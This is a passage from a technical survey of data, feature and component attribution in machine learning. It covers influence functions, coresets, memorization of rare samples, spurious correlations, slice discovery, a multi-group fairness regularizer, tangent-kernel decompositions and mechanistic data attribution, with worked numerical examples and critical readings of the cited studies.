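| With pair interactions | 52.7 | 63.4 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

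Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence was worse than choosing at random on six of the seven tasks. GSM8K accounts for about two thirds of the total shortfall, and on two tasks the difference is within the noise. Redundancy among the chosen examples is a likely cause. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, the top-ranked samples came from only a few classes, so a network trained on them could not learn the rest. Adding the pair term avoided this problem. Selection with the term beat random selection on every task and took only about 50 seconds more computation per task.

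The test shows that the sum of individual scores can be badly wrong, though the scores themselves may be right. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that have influenced a model most need not be the best ones to train it on next.

Researchers rarely test removal directly because retraining a language model takes so much compute. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that they therefore also judge attribution by how useful it is in other tasks, such as detecting hallucinations or tracing facts. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) did retrain from scratch without the top-ranked samples, and measured how much the loss rose on text that the original model had generated. The results supported a test that needs less compute, which measures how strongly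 those samples affect the probability of the text.

Barez and colleagues give an example of using influence functions to find a training sample that a text search could not. For a translation from English to Chinese, the influential samples included a passage of alternating English and Chinese sentences on an unrelated subject. The passage shared no wording with the output but plausibly helped teach the model to translate. A single example is suggestive, but only retraining without such passages would show whether the translation depended on them.

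Other evidence is less favorable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. *Under the Influence* (2026) objects that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check whether high-scoring examples had the property that mattered. For a question in French about a chemical reaction, for instance, the top-ranked documents might contain no chemistry and be influential because they are in French.

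*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists fact tracing among the standard tests. Fact tracing checks whether a method ranks the documents that support a known fact above others. A method that does well finds relevant documents, but it could still be wrong about influence, because if a hundred documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing.

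## Subgroups and representative subsets of the training data

A set of training samples can be important because it influences the model, because it represents the whole dataset (a coreset), or because it forms a subgroup on which the model behaves differently or performs worse.

These three kinds of set can differ even with only six samples. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to six scans, two identical ones from each of three scanners. The best slope is 1.

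| Scanner | Feature and label of each scan | Error at slope 1 | Slope without both scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 6) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (1, −4) | −5 | 1.17 |
| C | (2, 2) | 0 | 1 |

The scans from scanner A are the most influential pair, although the model predicts them fairly well. The model does worst on scanner B, but removing its scans moves the slope only from 1 to 1.17. Neither pair can replace the dataset, since A alone gives a slope of 1.2 and B alone gives −4. The smallest replacement is one scan from each scanner, with each scan counted twice. This subset gives the same total squared error as all six scans for every slope.

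### Coresets and data pruning

A coreset is a small weighted subset $C$ whose total loss $L_C$ stays close to the loss $L$ on all samples, whatever the parameters:

$$|L_C(\theta) - L(\theta)| \le \epsilon\, L(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Least squares with $p$ weights always has a coreset with zero error ($\epsilon = 0$) and at most $(p+1)(p+2)/2$ samples. A sample's squared error depends on its features and label only through their $(p+1)(p+2)/2$ squares and pairwise products, so the total loss depends only on the sums of these products over the samples. By Carathéodory's theorem, any sum of lists of $m$ numbers equals a weighted sum of at most $m$ of those lists, with no negative weights. The limit is 3 samples for a model with one weight, as in the example, and 66 for a model with ten, regardless of the size of the dataset.

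The limit grows quickly with the number of weights. At 52 weights it is 1,431 samples, more than the roughly 1,390 training scans in the Alzheimer's study.

For a network that can fit any labels, the guarantee fails unless every omitted sample duplicates one in $C$. Otherwise, some setting of the parameters fits every sample in $C$ exactly and gets an omitted sample wrong. Then $L_C$ is 0 and $L$ is not, so the inequality fails for every $\epsilon$ below 1.

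Data pruning only requires that a network trained on the subset still predicts well. It usually scores the samples, discards those with low scores and checks the result by retraining. One possible score counts how often the network forgets a sample, meaning that it misclassifies a sample it classified correctly earlier in training. Feldman and Zhang cite a 2019 study by Toneva and coauthors, which found that samples the network never forgets tend to contribute little.

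Feldman and Zhang removed the ImageNet training images with memorization scores of at least 0.3, and test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorized images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than random images did, even though some of them had wrong labels.

Samples that score high individually can still form a poor subset because they may duplicate one another, as they probably did in the fine-tuning experiment by Heo and colleagues.

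### Rare samples that are worth memorizing

According to Feldman's long tail theory, memorizing odd samples helps with new ones because data often contain many rare types that together make up a large share. Suppose a disease has 1,000 rare forms, each found in one of every 10,000 patients, and a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patients. About 368 of these forms will appear exactly once in the training data, and together they account for about 3.7% of future patients. If the model can recognize a form only after seeing it, it has to learn each of these forms from a single patient or fail on all later patients with that form.

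A mislabeled scan can look just like one from such a patient, since nothing else in the data supports its label. A training method that cannot distinguish the two has to memorize both kinds to do well on the rare forms. This helps only if wrong labels are not too common.

The theory predicts that many test images depend on a single training image. To test this, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and its presence raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. Of these, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images also looked alike; for example, both might show the same unusual kind of object.

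To save computation, they also tried retraining only the last layer on each random subset of CIFAR-100, another collection of photographs. This completely failed to detect memorized images, which suggests that most memorization happens in earlier layers.

Later work has mostly supported the theory. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that Zheng and Jiang found similar evidence in language tasks, but notes that the original proof assumes a specific data distribution. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that a model that has memorized rare features separately can sometimes handle new combinations of them.

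### Minority groups in larger models

Memorization is less useful when the members of a group share something that the model could have learned instead. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan et al., 2020) studies this problem in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognize blond hair, which is much more common among the women in the collection than among the men. Gender is therefore spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that it is linked to the label but does not define it. Blond men make up less than 1% of the images.

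Sagawa and colleagues gave the images of small groups more weight in training, so that every group counted equally. They then made the network wider and measured the worst-group error, which is the error rate in the group where it is highest. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on test images. Wide networks fitted every training image, but their worst-group error exceeded 60%, even though their average error was lower. Without the extra weight, networks of every size had a high worst-group error.

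Their explanation is that training favors solutions that memorize fewer samples. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training images follow the spurious correlation and 50 do not, and the true feature is hard to read and gives the wrong answer for 16% of images. To fit the data, a network that relies on the true feature has to memorize 160 images, while one that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize only the 50 exceptions. The second network will then fail on new images like those exceptions.

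Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with many noise features. Each memorized sample adds to the sum of the model's squared weights, so the minimum-norm solution relies on the spurious feature if the minority is small enough and the true feature is noisy enough. Weighting minority samples more heavily does not help, because a large enough model reaches the same solution regardless of the sample weights.

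Discarding most of the majority helps. With 50 images each from the majority and the minority, the network in the example would have to memorize 16 images if it used the true feature and 50 if it used the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues did this for CelebA by cutting every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training data.

| Model and training data | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
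|---|---|---|
| Small network, all images, small groups weighted more | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large network, 3.4% of images, groups of equal size | 11.1% | 15.1% |

This subset is useful but not representative, because its group proportions differ by design from those of the full training data. Building it requires knowing which group each image belongs to.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that a small share of a network's neurons memorizes minority samples. Interfering with those neurons substantially reduced accuracy on minority groups but barely affected the majority. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between avoiding a spurious correlation and keeping the test loss low. If new data contain the same correlation, relying on it can improve average performance, so an average score may not show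 that a model relies on it.

Other work looks for differences in how quickly a network learns the two kinds of sample. In a simplified model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that progress on majority samples always slows down. Progress on a minority sample speeds up if the spurious feature is strong enough, and otherwise slows down less than on a comparable majority sample. Such differences might help separate the groups without labels, though the overlap would cause some mistakes.

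### Finding subgroups without group labels

Often nobody has recorded which samples belong to an important subgroup. For example, some models for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. These models miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most, but hospital data may not show who has a drain. Slice discovery automatically searches for slices, which are sets of samples that share a property, where the model makes many errors. It normally uses labeled data held out from training, because a model that fits its training data exactly makes no errors on it.

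Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a method with three steps.

1. Represent the samples. A separate network, trained on pairs of images and descriptions, turns each image into a list of numbers $z$. It can turn text into a list of the same kind, so that an image and a fitting description end up close together.
2. Form slices. Domino groups samples that have similar images and similar errors. It fits a mixture model, which assigns each sample a probability of belonging to each slice $S_j$, by maximizing the product over all samples of

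$$\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z \mid S_j)\,P(y \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y \mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\hat y$ the model's prediction. A larger $\gamma$ puts more emphasis on errors and less on visual similarity.

3. Describe the slices. Domino averages the representations in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase that fits the difference best.

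Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, the model did badly on a known slice of the data. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

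The mixture model worked best for rare types and for slices with many wrong labels. For spurious correlations, a much simpler baseline that only grouped samples by their correct and predicted labels did better. That is plausible, because if a model mistakes blond men for dark-haired people, the group "blond but predicted not blond" will already consist largely of men.

These tests measure how often a method finds a slice that is known to exist. In practice, users also need to know how often a reported slice is real. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students slices from an object detector and asked them to describe where it failed. The researchers then collected new images that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those images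 than on the object in general.

| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Slices from Domino | 73% |
| Slices from PlaneSpot, another method | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Domino helped, but about a quarter of the problems that students inferred from its slices turned out not to be real. The difference between PlaneSpot and random errors was not statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted more of the images in a slice were no more likely to be correct, and the three students who saw the same slice all agreed on its meaning only 25% of the time.

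False discoveries happen partly because the methods look for errors. Suppose a detector misses 30% of stop signs in all weather, including snow. From 100 snowy photographs, a method could select 20 of the 30 misses, and the resulting slice would wrongly suggest that the detector does worse in snow. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore recommends collecting all the examples that fit a description, including the successes, before accepting the description.

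A subgroup can also have a high error rate by chance. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, a random group of ten samples has a 7% chance of containing at least three errors, so about 70 of 1,000 such groups would have an error rate of 30% or more. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares statistical corrections for this problem and favors one that first tests the subgroups that seem most likely to be problematic.

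Newer methods still use Domino for comparison. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures what fraction of a discovered slice belongs to a known slice, both among its ten top-ranked samples and across the whole discovered slice. Using both measures reveals slices that look pure in the top ten but are mixed further down the ranking.

### An earth mover's distance for many groups

If the groups are known, one can change the training so that the model treats them more alike. *Efficient Discrete Multi-Marginal Optimal Transport Regularization* (Mehta, Kline and colleagues, 2023) does this by adding a regularization term to the loss that compares histograms of the network's outputs for each group. The term is large when the histograms differ, so training reduces the differences along with the prediction error. The bins have soft edges, because otherwise small changes in an output would usually leave the counts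 unchanged and provide no gradient.

The distance between the distributions generalizes the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another. With more than two groups, one matches equal shares of all groups, and each match costs the number of bins between its lowest and highest member. The total cost of the best matching equals

$$D = \sum_b \Big[\max_g F_g(b) - \min_g F_g(b)\Big],$$

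where $F_g(b)$ is the share of group $g$ in bin $b$ or below. Take three groups whose outputs fall into low, middle and high bins.

| Group | Low | Middle | High | Share in low | Share in low or middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The distance is (0.6 − 0.4) + (1.0 − 0.6) = 0.6. Group 2 lies between the others at both steps, so it does not affect the distance, and training moves only groups 1 and 3 toward each other.

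A general solver for this matching problem needs one variable for every combination of bins. Ten groups with ten bins each have 10 billion combinations, and the solver that Mehta and colleagues tried ran out of memory. Their algorithm makes one pass over the bins and keeps track of what remains unmatched, as Mehta's blog post *discretized preferences are easy* explains. For ten groups with ten bins each, the algorithm reads only 100 numbers, and it does work in proportion to the number of groups. The same pass yields the gradient. Other methods compute an average distribution and move every group toward it, which takes much longer when there are many groups.

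Mehta and colleagues tested the regularizer on four datasets about credit, income and crime, with sensitive attributes such as gender and race. Their measures included the demographic parity gap, the largest difference between groups in the share of positive predictions. They chose the strongest regularization that did not reduce accuracy much, and averaged the results over three runs.

The results are hard to interpret because the summary table and the appendix label them differently. The summary's figures for the earth mover's regularizer appear in the appendix under a regularizer for equalized odds (equal error rates across groups), and vice versa. The paper does not explain the mismatch. The table gives the gap in percentage points under both labelings.

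| Dataset | No regularizer | Earth mover's, summary labels | Earth mover's, appendix labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 17 | 14 | 17 |
| Adult Income | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| Communities and Crime | 38 | 36 | 38 |
| ACS Income | 37 | 33 | 38 |

Under the summary's labels, the gap shrinks on all four datasets, though the changes for German Credit and Communities and Crime are within the variation between runs. Under the appendix's labels, it clearly shrinks only on Adult Income. So the evidence for speed is much stronger than the evidence for fairness.

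In another test, the regularizer acted on the network's internal representations, and a second network then predicted each person's group from them. On ACS Income, the regularizer lowered the second network's accuracy only from 98% to 96%, so the representations still revealed almost everyone's group.

Equal distributions are not always fair or accurate. If a disease is more common among older patients, a correct model should give them higher risk scores on average, and this regularizer would penalize it for doing so.

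Mehta thinks the method could be useful for combinations of attributes, whose number grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Nine yes-or-no attributes define 512 groups. With ten bins per group, that makes 5,120 numbers, which are still easy to compute. But many of these groups would contain few people, so the estimates of their distributions would be unreliable.

The regularizer also needs a group label for every training sample. It can show which of the given groups differ most, but it cannot discover a group that nobody has labeled. Slices from a method like Domino could serve as labels, but if a slice were a false discovery, training would correct a difference that does not exist.

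## One prediction divided by features, by parameters and by samples

A linear model with two features and two training samples can show how the three kinds of subset are connected. The samples are (1, 0) with label 2 and (1, 1) with label 3. Only the weights (2, 1) fit both, so the model predicts 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 for a new input (1, 2). The division by features is 2 + 2, and the division by parameters is the same because each feature has its own weight.

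To divide the prediction by samples, we write the weights in terms of the labels. The first sample contains only the first feature, so the first weight equals its label, 2. The second weight is the difference between the labels, 3 − 2 = 1. The prediction is therefore 2 + 2 × (3 − 2), which equals −1 times the first label plus 2 times the second, or −2 + 6. The first label has a negative coefficient because the new input lies beyond the second sample, so raising the first label would flatten the slope between the samples and lower the prediction.

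Both divisions add up the same four numbers.

| | Sample (1, 0) | Sample (1, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second feature | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Sum | −2 | 6 | 4 |

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, write the predictions of linear regression, decision trees and boosting in this way, as weighted sums of the training labels:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n s_i(x)\,y_i.$$

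For the minimum-norm solution of a linear regression, the list of weights is $s(x) = x^\top X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}$. In the example it is (−1, 2).

### Kernels, and a second division by samples

A kernel $\kappa(x, x')$ measures how similar two inputs are. It is the dot product of their features after some transformation, which may produce infinitely many new features. There is still a finite formula for the minimum-norm function that fits the data, as *Make the most of what you have* (2025) explains, because it is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs:

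$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,\kappa(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = K^{-1}y,$$

where $K$ is the table of similarities among the training inputs. In the example, with the ordinary dot product as the kernel, both $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are 1. The new input has a similarity of 1 to the first sample and 3 to the second, so the prediction is now 1 + 3. The first sample raises it by 1 instead of lowering it by 2.

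The two divisions describe different things. The −2 is the effect of the first label. If that label were 0 and the model were fitted again, the prediction would be 6. The 1 comes from writing the weights (2, 1) as the sum of the samples (1, 0) and (1, 1). Neither division gives the effect of removing a sample. Without the first sample, the minimum-norm weights are (1.5, 1.5) and the prediction is 4.5. Without the second, they are (2, 0) and the prediction is 2.

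| Quantity | Sample (1, 0) | Sample (1, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share by labels | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| Share by similarity | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Influence, by retraining without the sample | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Estimate from the influence function | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with the unlearning update, an exact fit makes the gradients zero, so the influence function gives zero for both samples.

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies the division by similarity to the last layer of a network, using the layer's inputs as the features. The division requires a penalty on large weights and training that has converged very precisely. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) used only a random part of the training set, and the resulting sums approximated the network's output worse than a constant would have. The paper names incomplete convergence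 as another possible cause. The theorem behind the division also doesn't apply directly to a whole multilayer network, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), or to ensembles of trees, according to *TREX* (2020).

*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) also divides each sample's share by feature, which gives a table like the one above for an image classifier. It replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier that depends only on the training samples near or beyond the boundary between classes, so most samples get a share of zero. Another method then traces each remaining share back to pixels in both the test image and the training image. For a slanted 9 that the model mistook for a 3, the pixels showed that the model had matched parts of the 9 to the three horizontal strokes of 3s in the training set. Strictly, the explanation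 applies to the network with the replaced layer, not the original.

Their comparison of methods also shows how much the choice of division matters. One test measured how often the top-ranked training image had the class the model predicted. Another measured how early a ranking exposed mislabeled training images, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random rankings would score about 10% on the first test and 0.5 on the second. For handwritten digits, influence functions restricted to the last layer scored 10.7% on the first test, which is close to chance, and 0.991 on the second. A method based on gradient similarity scored 97.9% on the first test but 0.030 on the second, far worse than chance.

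### Networks as linear models in their gradients

A network's prediction is not linear in its parameters, but it is approximately linear for small changes around the starting values $\theta_0$:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)^\top(\theta - \theta_0).$$

This is a linear model whose features are the entries of the gradient, one per parameter. We can therefore divide the change in a prediction since the start of training among the parameters, just as we divide a linear prediction among its features. We can also divide the change among the training samples, using the tangent kernel, which is the dot product of the gradients for two inputs.

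*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that training this approximate model by least squares adds a term that depends only on the starting parameters and is zero at the training points. The earlier example with a single patient has such a term. Training on features (1, 2) and label 5 changes the weights from (2, −1) to (3, 1), which predict 3 for a patient with features (1, 0). The starting weights already predicted 2 for this patient and the training sample added 1, so a division by samples that left out the starting weights would be incomplete.

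The approximation holds for a whole training run only under strong assumptions. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists infinitely wide layers, infinitely small training steps, unlimited training time and parameters that barely move from their starting values. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, avoid the last of these by making a new approximation at every step $t$ and adding up the results:

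$$f_{\theta_T}(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \sum_t \nabla f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)^\top \Delta\theta_t = f_{\theta_0}(x) - \sum_t\sum_i K_t(x, x_i)\,g_{it}.$$

Here $\Delta\theta_t$ is the change in the parameters, $g_{it}$ is the slope of the loss on sample $i$ with respect to the prediction for that sample, and $K_t$ is the tangent kernel multiplied by the step size. The first sum divides the prediction among the parameters, and the second divides it among the samples. For the two-sample model, training from zero weights gives shares of 1 and 3, the same as the division by similarity.

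Jeffares and colleagues tested the formula on a three-layer network that learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. With small training steps, the error was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than with a single approximation around the starting values. But the sums require the gradient for every training and test sample at every step, which is probably too much computation for very large networks.

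In the six-weight network from earlier, the slopes of the output with respect to the weights are 2, 1, 4, 2, 3 and 1 for the input (2, 1), and 1, 2, 0, 0, 3 and 0 for the input (1, 2). Multiplying them pair by pair and adding gives the tangent kernel for the two inputs, 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 9 + 0 = 13. A training step on the first input that moves the weights by 0.01 times its slopes should therefore raise the prediction for the second input by 0.13. The actual rise is 0.131. More than two thirds of this effect comes through a single weight, the output weight on $h_1$.

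### How sample influence passes through the parameters

The influence function, derived earlier, has the same structure. For a target $\varphi$ it estimates the influence of a sample $z$ as

$$I(z) \approx -\frac1n\,\nabla\varphi^\top H^{-1} g = -\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^p \frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial\theta_j}\,\big(H^{-1}g\big)_j.$$

A training sample's influence on a prediction is a product of the target's gradient, the inverse Hessian and the sample's gradient $g$. The sample can affect the prediction only by changing parameters, so its influence is a sum with one term per parameter. Keeping only the terms for a subset $P$ of the parameters gives the part of the influence that passes through $P$.

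One could instead restrict the Hessian to $P$ before inverting it. This requires much less computation, but it gives the influence that a sample would have if training could change only $P$. Suppose we add a third sample to the two in the example, with a small weight $\epsilon$, the same features as the second sample, (1, 1), and label 2 instead of 3. The best fit lowers the second weight by about $\epsilon$ and leaves the first unchanged, so the prediction for (1, 2) falls by $2\epsilon$, and the first weight's share of this is zero. But if the second weight is frozen, only the first can adjust to the new sample. It falls by $\epsilon/2$, and so does the prediction.

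The two versions agree if the Hessian has no nonzero entries linking $P$ to other parameters. EK-FAC assumes there are no such entries between layers, so a sample's influence is a sum over layers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied this sum to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. On average, influence was spread evenly over the layers. Text that was influential through the first and last layers was closer to the query in wording, while text that was influential through the middle layers was related to it more abstractly. The common shortcut of computing influence from the last layer alone can therefore miss these more abstractly related training samples.

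Grosse and colleagues also divided a training text's influence among its tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. This divides a sample by its own features. They warn that a token's share is not the effect of deleting that token, because the gradient at one position contains information from the entire text. For example, if a model gathers the meaning of a sentence at its punctuation marks, a comma could get the share that belongs to the words before it.

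### The case for a unified view

The formulas so far suggest that methods for one kind of subset should have counterparts for the others. Zhang and colleagues identify three techniques used in all three areas: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. The table gives one of their examples of each technique in each area.

| Technique | Input features | Training samples | Model components |
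|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbing items directly | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Learning a mask | L2X | none listed | Subnetwork probing |
| First-order gradients | Plain gradients | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Second-order gradients | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | none listed |
| Following a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
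| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

GradDot is the dot product of the gradients on a training sample and a test sample. Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching from a gradient, as EAP does for edges. COAR predicts the effect of switching off a set of components by adding their individual scores, so it misses redundancy and synergy for the same reason datamodels do.

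Zhang and colleagues see the empty cells as suggestions for new methods. They also point out that some ideas recur across the columns, such as averaging over random noise. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of an input, TRAK over several trained networks, and causal tracing over several corrupted runs. But the similarity is sometimes loose. Integrated gradients follows a path from one input to another, TracIn follows the parameters through training, and path patching follows a route through the network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these are different definitions of a path.

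Zhang and colleagues discuss several alternative views. Researchers who prefer to keep the fields separate can compare each method with its closest competitors: feature attribution with models that are interpretable by design, data attribution with coresets, and component attribution with pruning. Zhang and colleagues accept that such comparisons are easier within a field. Others would classify the methods differently, for instance by whether they work on any model. That distinction is useful for features but not for components, since methods that examine components always depend on the model's structure. Some methods also fall outside the three techniques, including sparse autoencoders, which break up a layer's activations into units that are easier to interpret. Saphra and Wiegreffe have argued that each community gives attribution its own meaning, which Zhang and colleagues consider compatible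 with their position.

That last point seems the most important, because answers produced by the same technique are not interchangeable. Suppose the training samples in the first example had been (1, 0) with label 2 and (0, 1) with label 1. The weights would again be (2, 1), and the prediction for (1, 2) would again divide into 2 + 2 by features, but by labels it would divide into 2 + 2 instead of −2 + 6. Two identical models can therefore have different divisions by sample, so analyzing the features or the finished weights cannot replace a record of the training data.

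Two models can also give a training sample the same share of a prediction but give a feature different shares. In the single-patient example, starting weights of (0, 0) and (2, −1) lead to predictions of 1 and 3 for a patient with features (1, 0). The training sample's share is 1 in both models, but the first feature's share is 1 in the first model and 3 in the second.

Zhang and colleagues want to use the three attributions together because the three can conflict. For example, an analysis of input features might show no reliance on a sensitive attribute, while an analysis of components shows neurons that encode a bias.

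### Mechanistic Data Attribution

The factorization through parameters makes it possible to ask which training samples built a particular component. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this mainly for induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B and later A again, an induction head raises the probability of B. For a head with parameters $P$, they score each training sample $z$ by

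$$I(z) = -\nabla_P \ell(z)^\top\, \hat H_P^{-1}\, \nabla_P f_{\text{probe}},$$

where $\hat H_P$ is an EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian restricted to $P$. The usual target, a test loss or a prediction, gives way to a probe $f_{\text{probe}}$ that measures how well the head does its job. For an induction head, the probe is the amount by which the head directly raises the score of the correct next token in artificial repeated sequences. A positive score means that more weight on the sample should strengthen the head.

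They also studied previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. For these heads, $P$ contains only the parameters that determine where the head attends, and the probe is the head's average attention to the preceding token.

To test the scores, Chen and colleagues retrained the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored every training sample in the period when the head forms, between 700 and 1,200 training steps depending on the model and head. In the deletion experiments, the model still received the highest-scoring samples, but the training procedure ignored their gradients, so the model did not learn from them.

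| Model | Removed, induction head | Share of scored samples | Removed, previous-token head | Share of scored samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 9.8% | 100,000 | 8.1% |
| 31 million | 120,000 | 9.8% | 110,000 | 9.8% |
| 70 million | 100,000 | 9.8% | 80,000 | 8.7% |
| 160 million | 80,000 | 9.8% | 10,000 | 1.4% |

Removing these samples weakened or delayed the heads, while removing the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Inserting copies of the high-scoring samples made the heads form sooner, but inserting random samples did not. The high-scoring samples were often highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX, XML, database entries and meaningless repeated strings. A stricter control therefore inserted text matched to them in source, entropy (a measure of unpredictability) and repeated two- and three-token sequences. The samples chosen by influence still had a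 stronger effect on induction heads, so the scores capture more than repetition.

The heads still formed eventually, and models trained with deletions reached final scores similar to those of models trained with extra copies. In another run on the smallest model, Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the samples in the period under study, and the induction score still rose noticeably. They conclude that the high-scoring samples mainly affect how fast the heads develop, and that the heads are a product of the training data as a whole. They also describe the high-scoring samples as necessary for the heads, which is too strong because removing them only delayed the heads.

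These samples are also only loosely linked to one particular head. Samples chosen for one induction head also affected the other induction heads, while their scores for most other heads were roughly ten times smaller. This pattern links the samples to a function that several heads share. In the largest of the four models, the intervention lowered one head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. The formula covers only the direct effect on the chosen head, although removing a sample changes the whole model. For instance, an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Chen and colleagues leave separating such indirect effects to future work.

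The same limitation affects Chen and colleagues' evidence about in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. In their experiments, this ability rose and fell with the induction heads. They treat this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but they allow for hidden common causes. For example, repetitive text may train both the heads and other parts of the model that use context.

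In a practical application, Chen and colleagues had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 highest-scoring samples of the smallest Pythia model and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text to training raised the induction score by 10% to 16% in all four models by the end of the period. In the model with 160 million parameters, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558. Text based on that model's own top samples raised it only to 0.521. They also computed scores for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain them, so the causal evidence is limited to small models.

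*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) extends the approach to behaviors for which nobody has identified a component. The paper studies the refusal of harmful requests by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The method first fits a linear regression that predicts the model's tendency to refuse from 75 internal features found by a sparse autoencoder. It then simulates one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples and calculates how that step would change the regression's weights. It also separates the effect of changes in the internal features from the effect of changes in the tendency to refuse. One example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the link between violent requests and refusal, as expected, but also affected features for religious groups and copyright.

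Two people then reviewed the examples that the method had flagged for unintended effects. Fine-tuning without the examples they judged misaligned raised accuracy from 79.5% to 84.0% on 200 test prompts, a difference of nine prompts. Removing examples automatically gave only 80.0%. The experiment used one random seed and did not test removing the same number of examples at random, so the gain may have come from the size or balance of the remaining data. The regression also approximates the model poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

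## Why each kind of subset needs its own method

Removing a feature or a parameter changes one run of a trained model, whereas removing a training sample changes the model that training produces. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish feature and component methods, which work at test time, from removing data, which requires retraining. A technique shared across the three kinds of subset therefore approximates a different operation for each.

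| | Input features | Parameters | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | All parameters and the rest of the input | The input and all other parameters | The other samples and the training procedure, but not the parameters |
| Cost of one removal | One run of the model | One run per test input | One training run, or several to average out chance |
| What replaces the item | A filler, such as gray or a mask token | Zero, or a value from another run | Nothing |
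| Effect of a new random seed | The same feature can matter more or less | The same parameter can have a different role | Every retraining gives a somewhat different result |
| Meaning of a single item | Usually clear, as with a word or a blood pressure | None apart from the other weights | Usually clear, as with one patient's scan |

A random seed is the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the samples.

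Some methods are practical for one kind of subset but take too long for another. SPEX, for instance, needs 43,008 ablations in the setting described earlier. At a tenth of a second per run, ablating the words of a prompt takes about 72 minutes. Ablating training samples requires retraining the model each time, which at ten minutes per training run would take about 300 days.

### One training point and two exact fits

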